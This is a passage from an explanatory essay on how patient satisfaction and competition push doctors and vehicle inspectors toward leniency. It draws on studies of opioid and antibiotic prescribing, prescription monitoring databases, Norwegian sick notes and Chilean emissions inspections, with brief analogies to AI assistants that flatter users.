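*A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration* describes the research on adults in emergency departments as mixed. Some studies found that better pain management went with better ratings of care, while others found no relation between painkillers and satisfaction. Tayler Schwartz and colleagues, for example, found in 2014 that Press Ganey scores in emergency care were unrelated to whether patients had received painkillers.

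Hospitals that reduced their own prescribing provide better evidence, because the staff and the kinds of patient stay much the same. After Michigan introduced guidelines for nine common operations, 43 hospitals cut the average prescription from 26 opioid pills to 18 within a year. OR Manager reports that patients' ratings of pain and satisfaction were the same as in the six months before. A smaller study, *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, found that one institution cut opioids after hip surgery by 56.5%, while the average Press Ganey rating for pain control went from 4.78 to 4.76. Only 25 patients answered after the change, so the study could have missed a modest drop.

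Lagasse's *Opioid epidemic* describes a study of nearly 2,500 patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, who had taken high doses of opioids for at least six months. Reducing their doses did not lower their satisfaction with care, although long-term users might seem more likely to object.

These findings are compatible with Jerant's. Throughout the Michigan study, patients took only about half of the pills they received, so most of them probably never missed the pills that surgeons stopped prescribing. But a patient who asks for a drug and is refused notices. Similarly, users are less likely to notice when an AI company removes compliments they didn't request than when it trains an assistant to tell them they are wrong.

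### Whether satisfied patients are healthier

*The Cost of Satisfaction* raised the broader worry that satisfying patients might harm their health. Fenton and colleagues followed 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Participants rated how well doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and gave them enough time, and scored their care out of 10. The team then compared the most and least satisfied quarters in the following year, adjusting for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

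The most satisfied patients spent 8.8% more on health care overall and 9.1% more on prescription drugs, and their odds of a hospital admission were 12% higher. Fenton and colleagues could track deaths among 36,428 people, for an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied were 26% more likely to die (confidence interval 5% to 53%). About 4% of everyone tracked died, so this is roughly one extra death per 100 people. The researchers suggest that satisfied patients may receive more optional care, which brings side effects and complications.

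The study did not observe that mechanism, because it did not record what patients asked for or whether a treatment was unnecessary. The ratings also came from years before Medicare tied payments to satisfaction scores. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012) gives several methodological reasons why people who report better care might also use more of it and die sooner. The most natural is that seriously ill people see their doctors more often, depend on them and appreciate them.

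Fenton and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their satisfied patients were, on average, in better physical and mental health than the dissatisfied ones, and when they excluded people in poor health with three or more chronic diseases, the difference in mortality rose from 26% to 44%. A later national study, *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, also found that healthier people were more satisfied. These findings contradict the objection if it means that satisfied patients are generally sicker.

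A few hundred grateful patients with advanced cancer could still account for much of the link that Fenton and colleagues found between higher satisfaction and higher mortality, because only 1,396 people in the sample died. The eight conditions the study counted, such as diabetes, asthma and arthritis, do not include cancer. The adjustments for spending and self-rated health would capture part of this, but probably not all. The link between satisfaction and spending is easier to believe than the link between satisfaction and mortality.

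Studies that compare hospitals usually find that those with more satisfied patients also provide better care. *Relationship Between Patient Satisfaction With Inpatient Care and Hospital Readmission* (2011) found that hospitals with higher satisfaction with care and discharge planning had fewer readmissions within 30 days, even after adjustment for clinical quality. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites a review of 55 studies, most of which linked better patient experience to safer and more effective care. It also reports that Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at hospitals with high satisfaction scores, largely because patients needed less care afterwards and fewer returned.

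These are also correlations, and well-funded hospitals may be both safer and more pleasant. But the ratings could plausibly reflect quality of care. Hays, a survey researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that patients are the best source on communication, courtesy and access to care. A patient can tell whether a nurse explained when to take the tablets, and taking them correctly helps prevent readmission. Good care can therefore raise scores in general, while a particular justified refusal can still lower a doctor's score on the same survey.

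### What changed when Medicare began paying for scores

If payment for scores caused overprescribing, prescribing should have risen faster after 2012, or at least more at hospitals with money at stake. The national timing doesn't fit this prediction well. Tefera and Lehrman, officials at the agency being criticized, point out that opioid prescriptions had been increasing since the early 1990s and that overdose deaths rose most steeply in the early 2000s, before HCAHPS existed. Prescriptions peaked in the early 2010s, around the time that payment began. These dates are a matter of record, and they rule out the survey as the origin of the epidemic, but prescriptions might still have fallen sooner without the scores.

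Payment may not even have improved the scores. The Commonwealth Fund summarises a study of 3,452 hospitals in which overall patient ratings rose by 6.1 percentage points between 2008 and 2014. For several of those years CMS published the scores but paid nothing for them, so publicity may explain much of the rise. Hospitals with the lowest initial ratings improved most, as they would if the payments worked, but some of that improvement would have happened anyway because unusually low scores tend to be followed by more typical ones.

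*The Role of Patient Satisfaction in Hospitals’ Medicare Reimbursements* (Liu, Gauri and Jindal, 2020) concluded, according to Bateman, that dropping pain from the formula might make the payment programme less effective, since none of the other measures had improved much. If hospitals improved mainly on pain, they may have responded to the incentive despite its size. But better pain scores could come from more attentive nurses as well as from more opioids.

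A stronger test would compare general hospitals with small rural ones that Medicare classes as "critical access" hospitals. The rural hospitals can use the same survey, but the payment programme does not apply to them. If the payment incentive caused the overprescribing, opioid use should have grown more at the general hospitals after 2012 and fallen more once it ended. The comparison would have to account for differences in the patients rural hospitals treat and in how the epidemic affected their regions.

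### Removing the pain questions

In April 2016 the American Hospital Association (2016) urged CMS to suspend the use of the pain questions in payment but keep asking them and publishing the results. CMS proposed this in July and confirmed it in November. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* reports that the agency stated in its final decision that there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions had affected prescribing. CMS still wanted to remove any financial pressure doctors might feel. HealthLeaders quotes the health department's aim of reducing "even the perception" of such pressure.

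That is a reasonable reason for a policy if doctors act on what they believe. The policy's success then also depends on whether doctors hear about the change and whether their hospitals stop judging them by pain scores.

| Date | What happened to the pain questions |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Hospitals start asking them |
| 2008 | CMS starts publishing the results |
| 2012 | The results start to affect Medicare payments |
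| November 2016 | CMS decides to remove them from the payment formula |
| January 2018 | Questions about communication replace them in the survey |
| October 2019 | The survey no longer asks about pain |

The new questions in 2018 were meant to reward a different behaviour. According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, they asked how often staff talked with patients about how much pain they had and how to treat it. A doctor could refuse an opioid and still score well on both questions by talking with the patient. This seems a better design than the original, because the patient rates something that the doctor can always provide.

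The replacement questions were not used long enough to show whether they worked. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic* reports that some groups still feared pressure to prescribe, and in 2018 CMS proposed dropping these questions too, out of an "abundance of caution". Hospitals then lost a federal measure of pain, which affects most of their patients and which doctors had often left untreated, prompting the earlier campaign.

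No study seems to have isolated the effect of these changes on prescribing. The incentive disappeared at every general hospital at once, while states, insurers and hospitals were introducing their own limits on opioids. The start date is also unclear. According to Woolf's *Press Ganey response to CMS proposed changes to hospital VBP program*, the change began with payments for fiscal year 2018, which depended on patients who left the hospital during 2016. Most of those patients had already gone home by the time of the final decision in November. A researcher who looked for a sudden drop in prescribing at the start of fiscal year 2018 would be more than a year too late.

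The removal also left other ratings in place. Emergency doctors, through the American College of Emergency Physicians, were among those who pressed for the change, but HCAHPS had never surveyed the patients they sent home. Hospitals could still judge those doctors by Press Ganey scores.

### Adjusting for who the patients are

CMS adjusts HCAHPS scores for differences between hospitals' patients. In an invented example, 80% of older patients give top marks, but only 60% of younger ones do for the same care. A hospital where 70% of patients are older will score 74%, and one where 30% are older will score 66%. If CMS recalculates both scores as though half of each hospital's patients were older, both get 70%. CMS makes a similar correction for whether patients answered by post or telephone, and ran a large randomised experiment in 2016 to update it.

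CMS adjusts only the scores of whole hospitals, so when a hospital ranks its own doctors, their scores are not automatically adjusted. Lee, Altamirano and colleagues found that top Press Ganey ratings in an emergency department were associated with patients' age and race and with where in the department they were treated. A doctor can therefore look worse than a colleague merely because they saw different patients.

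Adjusting satisfaction scores for differences between patients makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't reduce the reward for granting requests. Two doctors with identical patients would still get different scores if only one of them granted every request.

### Teaching doctors how to refuse

Another approach is to make refusals less unpleasant. Jerant recommends training doctors to handle requests, and suggests "watchful waiting" as a middle course between agreeing at once and flatly refusing. With antibiotics, this can mean a delayed prescription, which patients use only if they don't improve. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* covers three trials comparing delayed prescriptions with immediate ones. Satisfaction was 96% with delayed prescriptions and 94% with immediate ones in the first trial, 93% and 96% in the second, and 77%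 and 91% in the third. Only the last difference was statistically significant, so patients usually accept the delay, but not always.

In two of the three trials, patients given a delayed prescription were also less likely than those given an immediate one to believe that antibiotics work for their illness (60% versus 87% in one trial, 46% versus 76% in the other). This could reduce future demand for antibiotics. A doctor who prescribes immediately confirms the patient's belief, and the patient may then credit the drug for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

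The largest study of trained doctors comes from Included Health, an American company that provides care by video. Its doctors and nurse practitioners take an antibiotics course that uses role play to teach them how to explain a refusal. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) analysed 47,695 rated visits for colds and bronchitis. Only 14.8% of the patients received antibiotics. The prescribing rate was almost 75% lower for upper respiratory infections and 50% lower for bronchitis than published figures for telemedicine.

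Of the patients who received an antibiotic, 97.7% gave five stars, compared with 95.6% of those who received another drug and 92.4% of those who received nothing. The gap between antibiotics and nothing was about 5 percentage points, compared with 19 in Martinez's study. The drop in ratings for refusing a prescription was small enough that few doctors would have noticed it. Doctors averaged 160 rated visits each, so a doctor's share of five-star ratings would vary by about 1.7 points through chance alone. A doctor who gave antibiotics to two thirds of patients and nothing to the rest would score less than one point above the company's actual average.

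Even a gap that small could matter if an employer ranked doctors by percentile, because almost all of them scored near the top. The study had no untrained group at the same company, so the training may not fully explain the result. Kambam and colleagues suggest that patients may have expected less, partly because the study excluded illnesses for which antibiotics sometimes help.

Explaining a refusal takes time. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes a study of children's telemedicine visits in which each extra six seconds raised the odds of a five-star rating by 3% when the doctor prescribed no antibiotic. At that rate, an extra minute would raise the odds by about a third. Extra time made no significant difference when the doctor prescribed an antibiotic. Kambam and colleagues found that longer visits helped a little whatever the patient received. The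 children's study also found that paediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors but had 50% higher odds of a five-star rating. Parents may trust a specialist's refusal more, or paediatricians may be better at explaining it.

Reducing antibiotic prescribing can have drawbacks for patients. *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care* reviews trials of several ways to do it. In one trial, 76.3% of patients whose doctors had taken part were at least very satisfied, compared with 63.2% of other patients. But in another, patients whose doctors had communication training took longer to recover, and in a third, patients who left without antibiotics were more likely to return within 30 days (1.41% against 0.43%).

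Doctors can also evade an antibiotic target by changing the diagnosis. Kambam and colleagues counted only colds and bronchitis, so a doctor who recorded the same symptoms as sinusitis could have prescribed an antibiotic without appearing in their figures. They could not check how often this happened, but they cite earlier research in which doctors under pressure to prescribe less changed their diagnoses in this way.

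## Patients who change doctors for opioids or sick notes

A patient who is unhappy with a refusal can leave the doctor as well as give a bad rating. A few patients collect prescriptions from several doctors, usually by hiding the earlier ones, and shared records make this harder. But the possibility of losing a patient can also influence a doctor who knows the patient's full history. Doctors whose income depends on keeping patients have a reason to grant requests even if few patients ever leave. Research on sick leave in Norway has measured this effect.

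### How common doctor-shopping is

Doctor-shopping means getting prescriptions for the same drug from several doctors who don't know about one another. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”*, McDonald and Carlson (2013) used records of 146 million opioid prescriptions that American pharmacies filled in 2008. The records don't show why a patient saw several doctors, and the reason can be a good one, such as a referral to a specialist, so they looked for a group of patients who saw far more doctors than ordinary care would explain.

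They took everyone who had bought an opioid in January or February and counted how many doctors prescribed opioids to each person during the rest of the year. A model that treated all 19 million patients as one population predicted that about 19,000 would have more than five prescribers. The real number was 359,000. A model with three groups fitted the data much better. Most patients belonged to a group that averaged less than one prescriber over those ten months, while the most extreme group averaged about ten.

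The extreme group contained about 135,000 people, or one patient in 143. They bought an average of 32 opioid prescriptions each that year. Together they accounted for 1.9% of all opioid prescriptions and 4% of the drugs by weight. McDonald and Carlson consider these figures approximate upper bounds, and they could not tell whether any particular person was misusing the drugs.

Other estimates vary with the definition of doctor-shopping. *The majority of opioid prescriptions in Israel between 2010 and 2020* cites studies in which doctor-shoppers made up 1% to 7.5% of opioid patients. One Californian analysis attributed 12.8% of the state's opioid prescriptions to doctor-shopping. It counted anyone who got the same drug from two doctors and two pharmacies within 30 days, which would include some patients whose usual doctor was on holiday.

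If McDonald and Carlson are right, about 96% of the opioids went to people who did not fit the pattern, so doctor-shopping was a small part of the opioid problem. But counting prescribers misses patients who leave a strict doctor for a lenient one and stay. Even people who see many doctors may rely on one of them. In another Californian study, which the Israeli paper cites, doctor-shoppers got 40% of their opioids (adjusted for strength) from their main doctor and 9% from doctors who had prescribed to them once.

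People can likewise ask one AI assistant after another until one agrees, and that assistant usually has no record of the others' answers.

### Databases that show a patient's prescriptions

Nearly every American state has a prescription drug monitoring programme, which gives doctors the information that doctor-shoppers hide. When a pharmacy dispenses an opioid, it reports the sale to the state's database. Before prescribing, the next doctor can check what the patient has received, how much and from whom. A doctor who finds five recent prescriptions from five other doctors can refuse to write another, or ask the patient about addiction.

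A prescription monitoring programme fails if doctors don't use it. Buchmueller and Carey (2017) report in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* that fewer than one in ten Florida doctors had created an account a year after the state's voluntary programme began. In Rhode Island, doctors checked the database for only about 10% of prescriptions. Some states then required doctors to check their databases. When New York did so in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

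Buchmueller and Carey compared how Medicare patients' opioid use changed between 2007 and 2013 in states that introduced such a duty and states that did not. Voluntary databases had no measurable benefit. In the ten states with a duty, the share of opioid users with five or more prescribers in a half-year fell by 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by 16%. The number of people who saw at least four new doctors in a half-year fell by about 14%. The laws had no effect on the use of antidepressants or statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), as one would expect if the laws caused the change in opioid use.

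Most of the behaviour remained after the 8% reduction. Some patients seem to have avoided the check by crossing state lines. The states' databases were poorly connected, and the use of out-of-state prescribers rose, although the evidence for that rise is weaker. The share of opioid users taking very high doses did not change, and opioid poisonings did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

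Some states required a check only if the doctor was already suspicious, which helps little when a patient is good at hiding the truth. Laws that covered all doctors and patients reduced the quantity of opioids most. Ukert and Polsky (2023) likewise found that only the broadest laws reduced prescribing after emergency visits by working-age people.

Requiring doctors to check a prescription database may matter less if the database is easy to use. In the Australian state of Victoria, doctors' prescribing software displays a warning when a patient has seen four or more prescribers within 90 days. Picco, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation*, found that the rate of patients with that many prescribers fell by 15.4% as soon as the system became available, while use was still voluntary. They used drugs the system didn't monitor as a comparison,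 to account for other changes in how often patients saw several doctors. The rate did not fall further when use became compulsory a year later. But doctors may have started early because they knew the requirement was coming, and the compulsory phase coincided with the start of the pandemic.

Picco and colleagues also found that 96% of episodes with four or more prescribers happened within a single clinic. Those doctors could presumably read one another's notes, so many of these patients were probably seeing whoever was available rather than deceiving anyone.

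### Whether information or effort reduces prescribing

A duty to check a database gives doctors information, but it also makes opioids more trouble to prescribe. *Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2022) separated these effects using insurance claims from Kentucky, which introduced a broad duty in July 2012. The study looked at emergency departments, where patients generally can't choose their doctor, and compared Kentucky with 34 states that had no such duty.

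Their method relies on patients who had not filled an opioid prescription in the previous six months. A search for one of these patients turns up nothing that should make a doctor more cautious. If doctors prescribe fewer opioids to them anyway, the likely reason is the effort of logging in.

| Emergency patients | Change in the share receiving an opioid (percentage points) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
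| All | −2.3 | −9% |
| No opioid in the previous six months | −1.5 | −7% |
| An opioid in the previous six months | −3.5 | −11% |
| Three or more recent prescribers or pharmacies | About −9 | −20% |

Information accounted for roughly a third of the total fall. The rate fell by an extra 2 points among patients with a recent opioid prescription, which reflects what doctors learned from the database. These patients made up about 38% of emergency patients in Kentucky, so information reduced the overall rate by about 0.38 × 2 ≈ 0.8 points. In a fuller analysis, Alpert and colleagues attribute 31% of the fall to information and 69% to effort, though part of the 69% could come from doctors being reminded that the state was watching.

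Doctors seem to have made the small extra effort to prescribe opioids when patients needed them. Prescribing hardly changed for conditions that clearly justify an opioid, such as fractures, but it fell by 6 percentage points, or 16%, for conditions that clearly don't, such as low back pain.

These emergency doctors had little reason to worry about losing a patient. A family doctor who does worry about this may be more willing to spend two minutes logging in than to refuse, so the same duty could have less effect in an ordinary practice.

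### Patients in pain and moves to heroin

Alpert and colleagues did not measure pain, so the fracture results are only indirect evidence that patients who needed relief still got it. People who have taken opioids for months also risk withdrawal if they stop suddenly. In *Prescription opioid supply‐restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications*, Nielsen, Picco and colleagues (2025) cite research linking restrictions or discontinuation to uncontrolled pain, psychological distress and suicide attempts.

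Some people who lose a prescription turn to illegal drugs. NBER's *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022) summarises a study by Simone Balestra and colleagues, who compared states before and after they introduced databases. The number of patients receiving opioids fell by 13%, and deaths involving common prescription opioids fell by 7%. But the share of people reporting heroin use rose by 8%, and additional deaths from heroin and fentanyl cancelled out the lives saved. Balestra and colleagues estimate that one in six people who lost access to prescription opioids started using heroin.

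Studies disagree about the effects of monitoring opioid prescriptions. UPI's *Programs to monitor opioid drug use may drive some to heroin* (2018) describes a review of 17 studies, of which ten linked monitoring to fewer opioid overdose deaths and three found an increase in heroin deaths. The Rheumatologist reports that Mir Ali and colleagues found no increase in people starting heroin. The studies cover different years and mix voluntary databases with compulsory ones. Heroin and fentanyl were also spreading for other reasons during this period, so it is hard to tell how many deaths the databases caused.

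The Australian evidence is more encouraging. Nielsen and colleagues followed people in Victoria who had recently received opioids and compared them with similar patients who had not. In 2020 the state made its database compulsory and the national government tightened its subsidies for opioids. Emergency visits involving substances other than opioids immediately rose by about 11 a month per 100,000 patients relative to the comparison group, but by March 2022 they were below their earlier level. Visits for self-harm did not change significantly. The study can't separate the effects of the two policies. Most opioid deaths in Australia involve prescription drugs, so the results may not apply where illegal opioids are more common.

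The databases were a response to deception, but they also affect honest patients. A doctor who correctly refuses a suspicious request can still leave the patient worse off if the patient can't get treatment for the addiction behind it.

### Sick notes in Norway

Norwegian employees who are ill receive full pay, up to an income ceiling, from the first day for up to a year. The employer pays for the first 16 days and taxpayers cover the rest. An absence of more than three days normally requires a doctor's certificate, usually from the patient's general practitioner (GP), who therefore acts as a gatekeeper to longer paid sick leave.

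Patients choose their GP and can switch online up to twice a year if the new doctor has room. About 95% of GPs run their own practices. In 2015 they received about $50 a year for each patient on their list, whether or not the patient visited, plus fees for consultations and treatment. A GP can therefore lose a patient by refusing a sick note but loses nothing by granting one generously.

Markussen and Røed (2016), in *The Market for Paid Sick Leave*, studied 2.5 million workers and about 6,800 GP practices from 2002 to 2010. Lenient doctors might simply have sicker patients, so the researchers used workers who changed doctors to separate the two. In simplified form, their model is

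sick days in a month = worker's usual level + effect of age + doctor's leniency + chance.

If people who move from one doctor to another tend to take half a day more sick leave each month afterwards, the second doctor is rated half a day more lenient. This method could go wrong if people move to particular doctors just as their health gets worse. Leniency seems to vary a lot. The gap between doctors at the 10th and 90th percentiles of leniency was about one day a month, compared with an average of 1.8 certified days per worker.

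Markussen and Røed then examined 394,720 occasions on which a worker chose a new GP, from an average of about 75 in the area. They measured each doctor's reputation by leniency toward other patients over the previous year. In their model, the odds of choosing one doctor over another are multiplied by

e^(0.134 × difference in leniency),

where the difference is in days per month. One extra day raises the odds by about 14%. If two doctors were otherwise identical, 53 of every 100 patients would choose the more lenient one. Among workers who had received a sick note in the previous month, who had more reason to care, 57 would.

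These preferences are mild. Being within walking distance instead of ten minutes away by car multiplied a doctor's odds of being chosen by more than five. Most workers seemed to avoid very strict doctors more than they sought out very lenient ones. Lenient doctors may also be friendlier or better listeners, so some patients may have chosen them for their manner rather than for an easy sick note.

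### How GPs respond to competition

Doctors became more lenient when they needed patients. Markussen and Røed tracked the same GPs over time and measured competition by the vacancy rate, the share of places on doctors' lists that were empty. When the local vacancy rate rose by 10 percentage points, self-employed GPs certified about 0.019 more days of sick leave a month per worker, an increase of about 1%. Vacancies on a doctor's own list had a smaller effect. GPs on a fixed salary showed no significant response to either, although there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

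Self-employed GPs certified about 7% more sick leave than salaried ones. Doctors who choose a salary may differ in other ways, so Markussen and Røed also looked at doctors who switched between the two kinds of contract, and the results suggested that the contract explained about half the gap. They estimate that paying every GP a salary would reduce sick leave in Norway by 3% to 4%, and by about 7% in the areas with the most competition. The estimate is fragile because only 47 doctors changed contracts.

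Evidence from Sweden points to an effect of similar size. A 2007 reform let counties make it easier for new GP practices to open and for patients to choose among them. Markussen and Røed cite a Swedish Social Insurance Inspectorate study that found the stronger competition raised the number of certified absences by about 3.5%.

One reason the Norwegian effect isn't larger is that more than half of GPs' patient lists were full at any given time. The doctors whose lists were almost always full were also stricter than average, and Markussen and Røed calculate that sick leave would be 5.5% lower if everyone had a doctor like them. Patients evidently valued these doctors for other reasons. Less popular doctors seem to have been lenient partly to compete for patients.

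Comparing doctors' popularity would therefore give the wrong answer. Across Norway, lenient doctors had slightly fewer patients than strict ones, even though leniency itself attracted patients. Similarly, an AI company with an excellent model might be able to make it more candid than a weaker rival's and still compete.

Competition doesn't increase every service equally. Markussen and Røed cite Norwegian research in which it had little or no effect on referrals to specialists. A GP who refuses a referral may lose the patient, but granting it means giving up the chance to earn fees by treating the patient. An antibiotic prescription doesn't send the patient elsewhere, and the harm from drug resistance falls mainly on other people, so a GP's incentives for prescribing antibiotics are closer to those for sick notes.

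### The same doctor with and without competition

Brekke, Holmås and colleagues (2017), in *Competition and Physician Behaviour*, tested more directly how the fear of losing patients affects doctors. Many Norwegian GPs also work shifts at local emergency centres, where patients see whichever doctor is available. A GP who refuses a stranger a sick note there loses no future income. Doctors usually earn the same fees per consultation at the centres as in their own practices, so the main financial difference is whether the patient might leave.

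The study used almost 2.5 million consultations from 2006 to 2014 for ten common acute problems, such as respiratory infections. It compared each doctor's decisions in the two settings and adjusted for lasting differences between patients. Self-employed GPs were 12 percentage points more likely to issue a sick note in their own practice than at the emergency centre. For GPs who received a salary in their own practice, the difference was 7.5 points.

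Patients at the emergency centres were probably sicker, since more of them went on to hospital. That should have led to more sick notes there, so it can't explain the result. Brekke and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- A GP may find it harder to refuse someone familiar. But self-employed doctors who had taken over a practice within the past year, and so hardly knew their patients, showed about the same difference. Among salaried doctors in new practices it was smaller and no longer statistically significant.
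- Patients may visit their own GP to renew an existing sick note. Leaving out people who were already on sick leave made the differences somewhat smaller.
- Emergency doctors may tell patients to ask their own GP for the certificate. Leaving out patients who saw their GP within three days of an emergency visit changed almost nothing.

The most revealing check used cases where GPs happened to see their own patients at the emergency centre. These patients could still change doctors, so the GP had the usual reason to please them. The gap between the two settings shrank from 12 points to 3 for self-employed GPs and disappeared for salaried GPs. The building and the pressure of an emergency shift therefore can't explain most of the original gap. GPs may also recognise their own patients, so this check can't separate the effect of competition from that of familiarity, but the results from new practices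 help to do so.

The gap was also larger in municipalities with more GPs to choose from. Among self-employed GPs in new practices, the gap was large for those with room for more patients but not significant for those with full lists. These results all fit well with the explanation that GPs compete for patients.

The 12-point gap and Markussen and Røed's much smaller figure of 3% to 4% measure different things. Brekke and colleagues looked at whether a single visit for an acute problem ended with a sick note. Markussen and Røed estimated how the total number of sick days would change if doctors received a salary but patients could still choose their doctor.

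Neither study assessed whether individual patients were fit to work. Brekke and colleagues point out that emergency doctors might examine patients less thoroughly and that rest can speed recovery, so some of the extra sick notes were probably justified. The studies show that the same doctor applies a more generous standard to patients who can leave, but not which standard is right.

### What the remedies cost

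Shared records help a doctor who would refuse if they knew the facts. They do little about Norwegian sick notes, because the GP already knows the patient and has a financial reason to agree. In the United States, shared records may also discourage patients from telling a doctor about an addiction, because the police can consult some of the databases. Only clinicians can consult the Australian databases. American doctors have complained about the paperwork and about how hard it is to interpret a list of prescriptions without knowing the reasons for them.

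Victoria's automatic warnings seem to have reduced the number of patients with many prescribers, which only requires giving doctors information. But in Kentucky, most of the fall in opioid prescribing happened because checking the database took effort. Alpert and colleagues warn that removing this effort by making databases more convenient could bring back some inappropriate prescriptions.

Paying doctors a salary weakens the reward for pleasing patients but doesn't remove it. Salaried GPs in Brekke and colleagues' study were still more lenient in their own practices, perhaps because they cared about their patients or wanted to avoid an argument. A salary also gives doctors less reason to take on more patients or see them quickly. In Brekke and colleagues' theoretical model, a mainly self-interested salaried doctor may even be strict to keep patients away. Norway's experience is weak evidence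 of how moving all GPs to salaries would affect access, because municipalities offer salaries mostly in rural areas that struggle to attract doctors.

A more radical solution is to give the decision to someone the patient doesn't choose, as some places do with car inspections. Judging by the emergency centres, this could make sick notes considerably harder to get. But a stranger knows less about the patient's history and may wrongly refuse someone whose illness is hard to see, such as depression. Patients would also need a second appointment, which would burden people who are ill and a health service short of doctors. On the other hand, they might speak more openly to a GP who no longer controlled their sick pay.

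Governments could also reduce leniency by limiting the number of doctors, since GPs with full lists lose little if a disappointed patient leaves. But that would leave people with fewer appointments and make it harder to leave a careless doctor. Brekke and colleagues suggest that changing how doctors are paid may be better than restricting patients' choice.

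## Vehicle inspection when drivers choose the inspector

Leniency is easier to recognise in vehicle inspections than in sick notes, because an exhaust test measures a definite quantity and the same car is tested every year.

The interests are also unusually clear. Drivers want a pass, deserved or not, because a failed test means paying for repairs, while other people breathe most of the exhaust. A lenient inspector doesn't need to mislead the client, unlike the advisers in many economic models. Governments can decide how many stations may open, so researchers can observe what happens when competition suddenly increases.

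### New stations in Chile

Most vehicles in Chile need a yearly inspection, which covers exhaust emissions and the safety of parts such as the brakes and steering. Private stations do the inspections, and drivers can go to any of them. Companies bid for the right to run stations, usually for ten years, and the winning bid sets the inspection price, which averages about $20. Stations may not repair cars, sell parts or advertise, so they have few legal ways to attract drivers apart from a good location and short queues.

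Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. Between 2015 and 2024, Chile's transport ministry let additional inspection companies into 13 local markets outside Santiago, on different dates. The ministry did this mainly because the number of cars had grown, so the timing probably had little to do with how strict the existing stations were. Cars in Chile keep the same licence plate for life, so the researchers could compare the same car at the same station before and after a rival arrived. They used markets without a new rival to account for other changes over time.

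A new rival raised the overall pass rate for older cars at existing stations by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rates for the smog and safety checks each rose by about 5 points. Before the rival opened, 90% of these cars had passed the smog check, so the increase cut smog-check rejections roughly in half.

Pass rates started to rise about six months before a new station opened. The ministry usually announces new stations long in advance, and Barahona and colleagues suggest that existing stations were building a reputation for easy passes before the competitor arrived. In Vallenar, a small town north of Santiago, the only station's pass rate rose sharply when a competitor arrived in 2017, and both stations settled at the higher level.

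Among cars 15 to 20 years old, the first rival seems to account for about two thirds of the total effect of competition on pass rates. The pass rate was 6.0 percentage points higher with two companies in a market than with one, 6.8 points higher with three, and 9.1 points higher with four or more.

That conclusion relies heavily on Vallenar and Los Andes, the only two markets that went from one company to two. The other 11 already had at least two companies, yet the average effect across all 13 was about as large as the estimated effect of a first rival, which is hard to explain if later rivals add little. The evidence that a new competitor makes stations more lenient is therefore stronger than the evidence about which competitor matters most. The estimates are smaller and less precise without an adjustment for each station's long-term trend, though two other statistical methods gave results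 similar to the main ones.

Inspections also became 26% shorter, falling from about 25 minutes to 18.5. Stations may have become more efficient, less thorough, or both. The researchers detected no other improvement in service from competition in government inspectors' reports, which covered problems such as dirty premises, missing signs and closed lanes.

### Whether the extra passes polluted the air

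Barahona and colleagues also examined hourly measurements of fine particles in 17 markets, seven of which had gained a competitor. They left out southern Chile, where wood stoves produce most of this pollution. In the markets with a new competitor, fine particles increased by about 20%.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The researchers separately estimate that competition raises vehicle emissions by 31.3% in Santiago, the most competitive market. If vehicles produced half of a town's fine particles, that increase would raise fine-particle pollution by about 16%, and a single new rival should have a smaller effect. The measured increase also faded after two years, although pass rates stayed high. A Chilean master's thesis, *Smog-Checks and Local Air Pollution* (2018), found smaller effects. When rejections rose by one standard deviation, carbon monoxide fell by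 5.1%, nitrogen dioxide by 6% and coarser particles by 1.4%.

Evidence from California is less favourable to inspections. Sanders and Sandler (2017), in *Technology and the Effectiveness of Regulatory Programs Over Time*, found that repairing and retesting failed cars improved local air only when the cars were from the mid-1980s or earlier. Repairs may have lasted longer in Chile. In towns with a single inspection company, a car that had failed was 12 percentage points more likely to pass its next inspection, and the effect was still about 4 points four inspections later. Lenient inspectors do more damage where a failed test would have led to a lasting repair.

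### Why two stations may both become lenient

Barahona and colleagues explain the stations' behaviour with a game between two companies that charge the same price and share a fixed number of drivers. Each can test honestly or pass cars that should fail. A lenient station attracts more drivers, but some still prefer the shorter queue at an honest one. A lenient company also risks having the government cancel its right to operate.

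Suppose 300 drivers a month each pay $20, and the risk of punishment costs a lenient station $5.50 for every car it inspects. If only one station is lenient, it gets 200 of the drivers. The table shows what a station earns each month in this invented example, ignoring running costs.

| The station's choice | If its rival is honest | If its rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | $3,000 | $2,000 |
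| Lenient | $2,900 | $2,175 |

Each company does best by copying its rival, so there are two stable outcomes: both are honest or both are lenient. Each earns $825 more when both are honest. But a company that considers its rival equally likely to be honest or lenient expects $2,500 from honesty and about $2,538 from leniency, so leniency is the safer choice. A company that owned both stations would get all 300 drivers either way, and would earn $6,000 by being honest and $4,350 by being lenient.

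With these figures, leniency is more profitable whatever the rival does if the expected punishment is below $5 a car, and honesty is more profitable if it is above about $6.67. Between those amounts, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The companies in Chile had good reason to settle on honesty, but the rise in pass rates suggests they did not.

In the model, leniency can also decline in very crowded markets. If many stations are already lenient, another that becomes lenient attracts few extra drivers and still risks punishment, so some stations may prefer to stay honest. The Chilean data only weakly support this.

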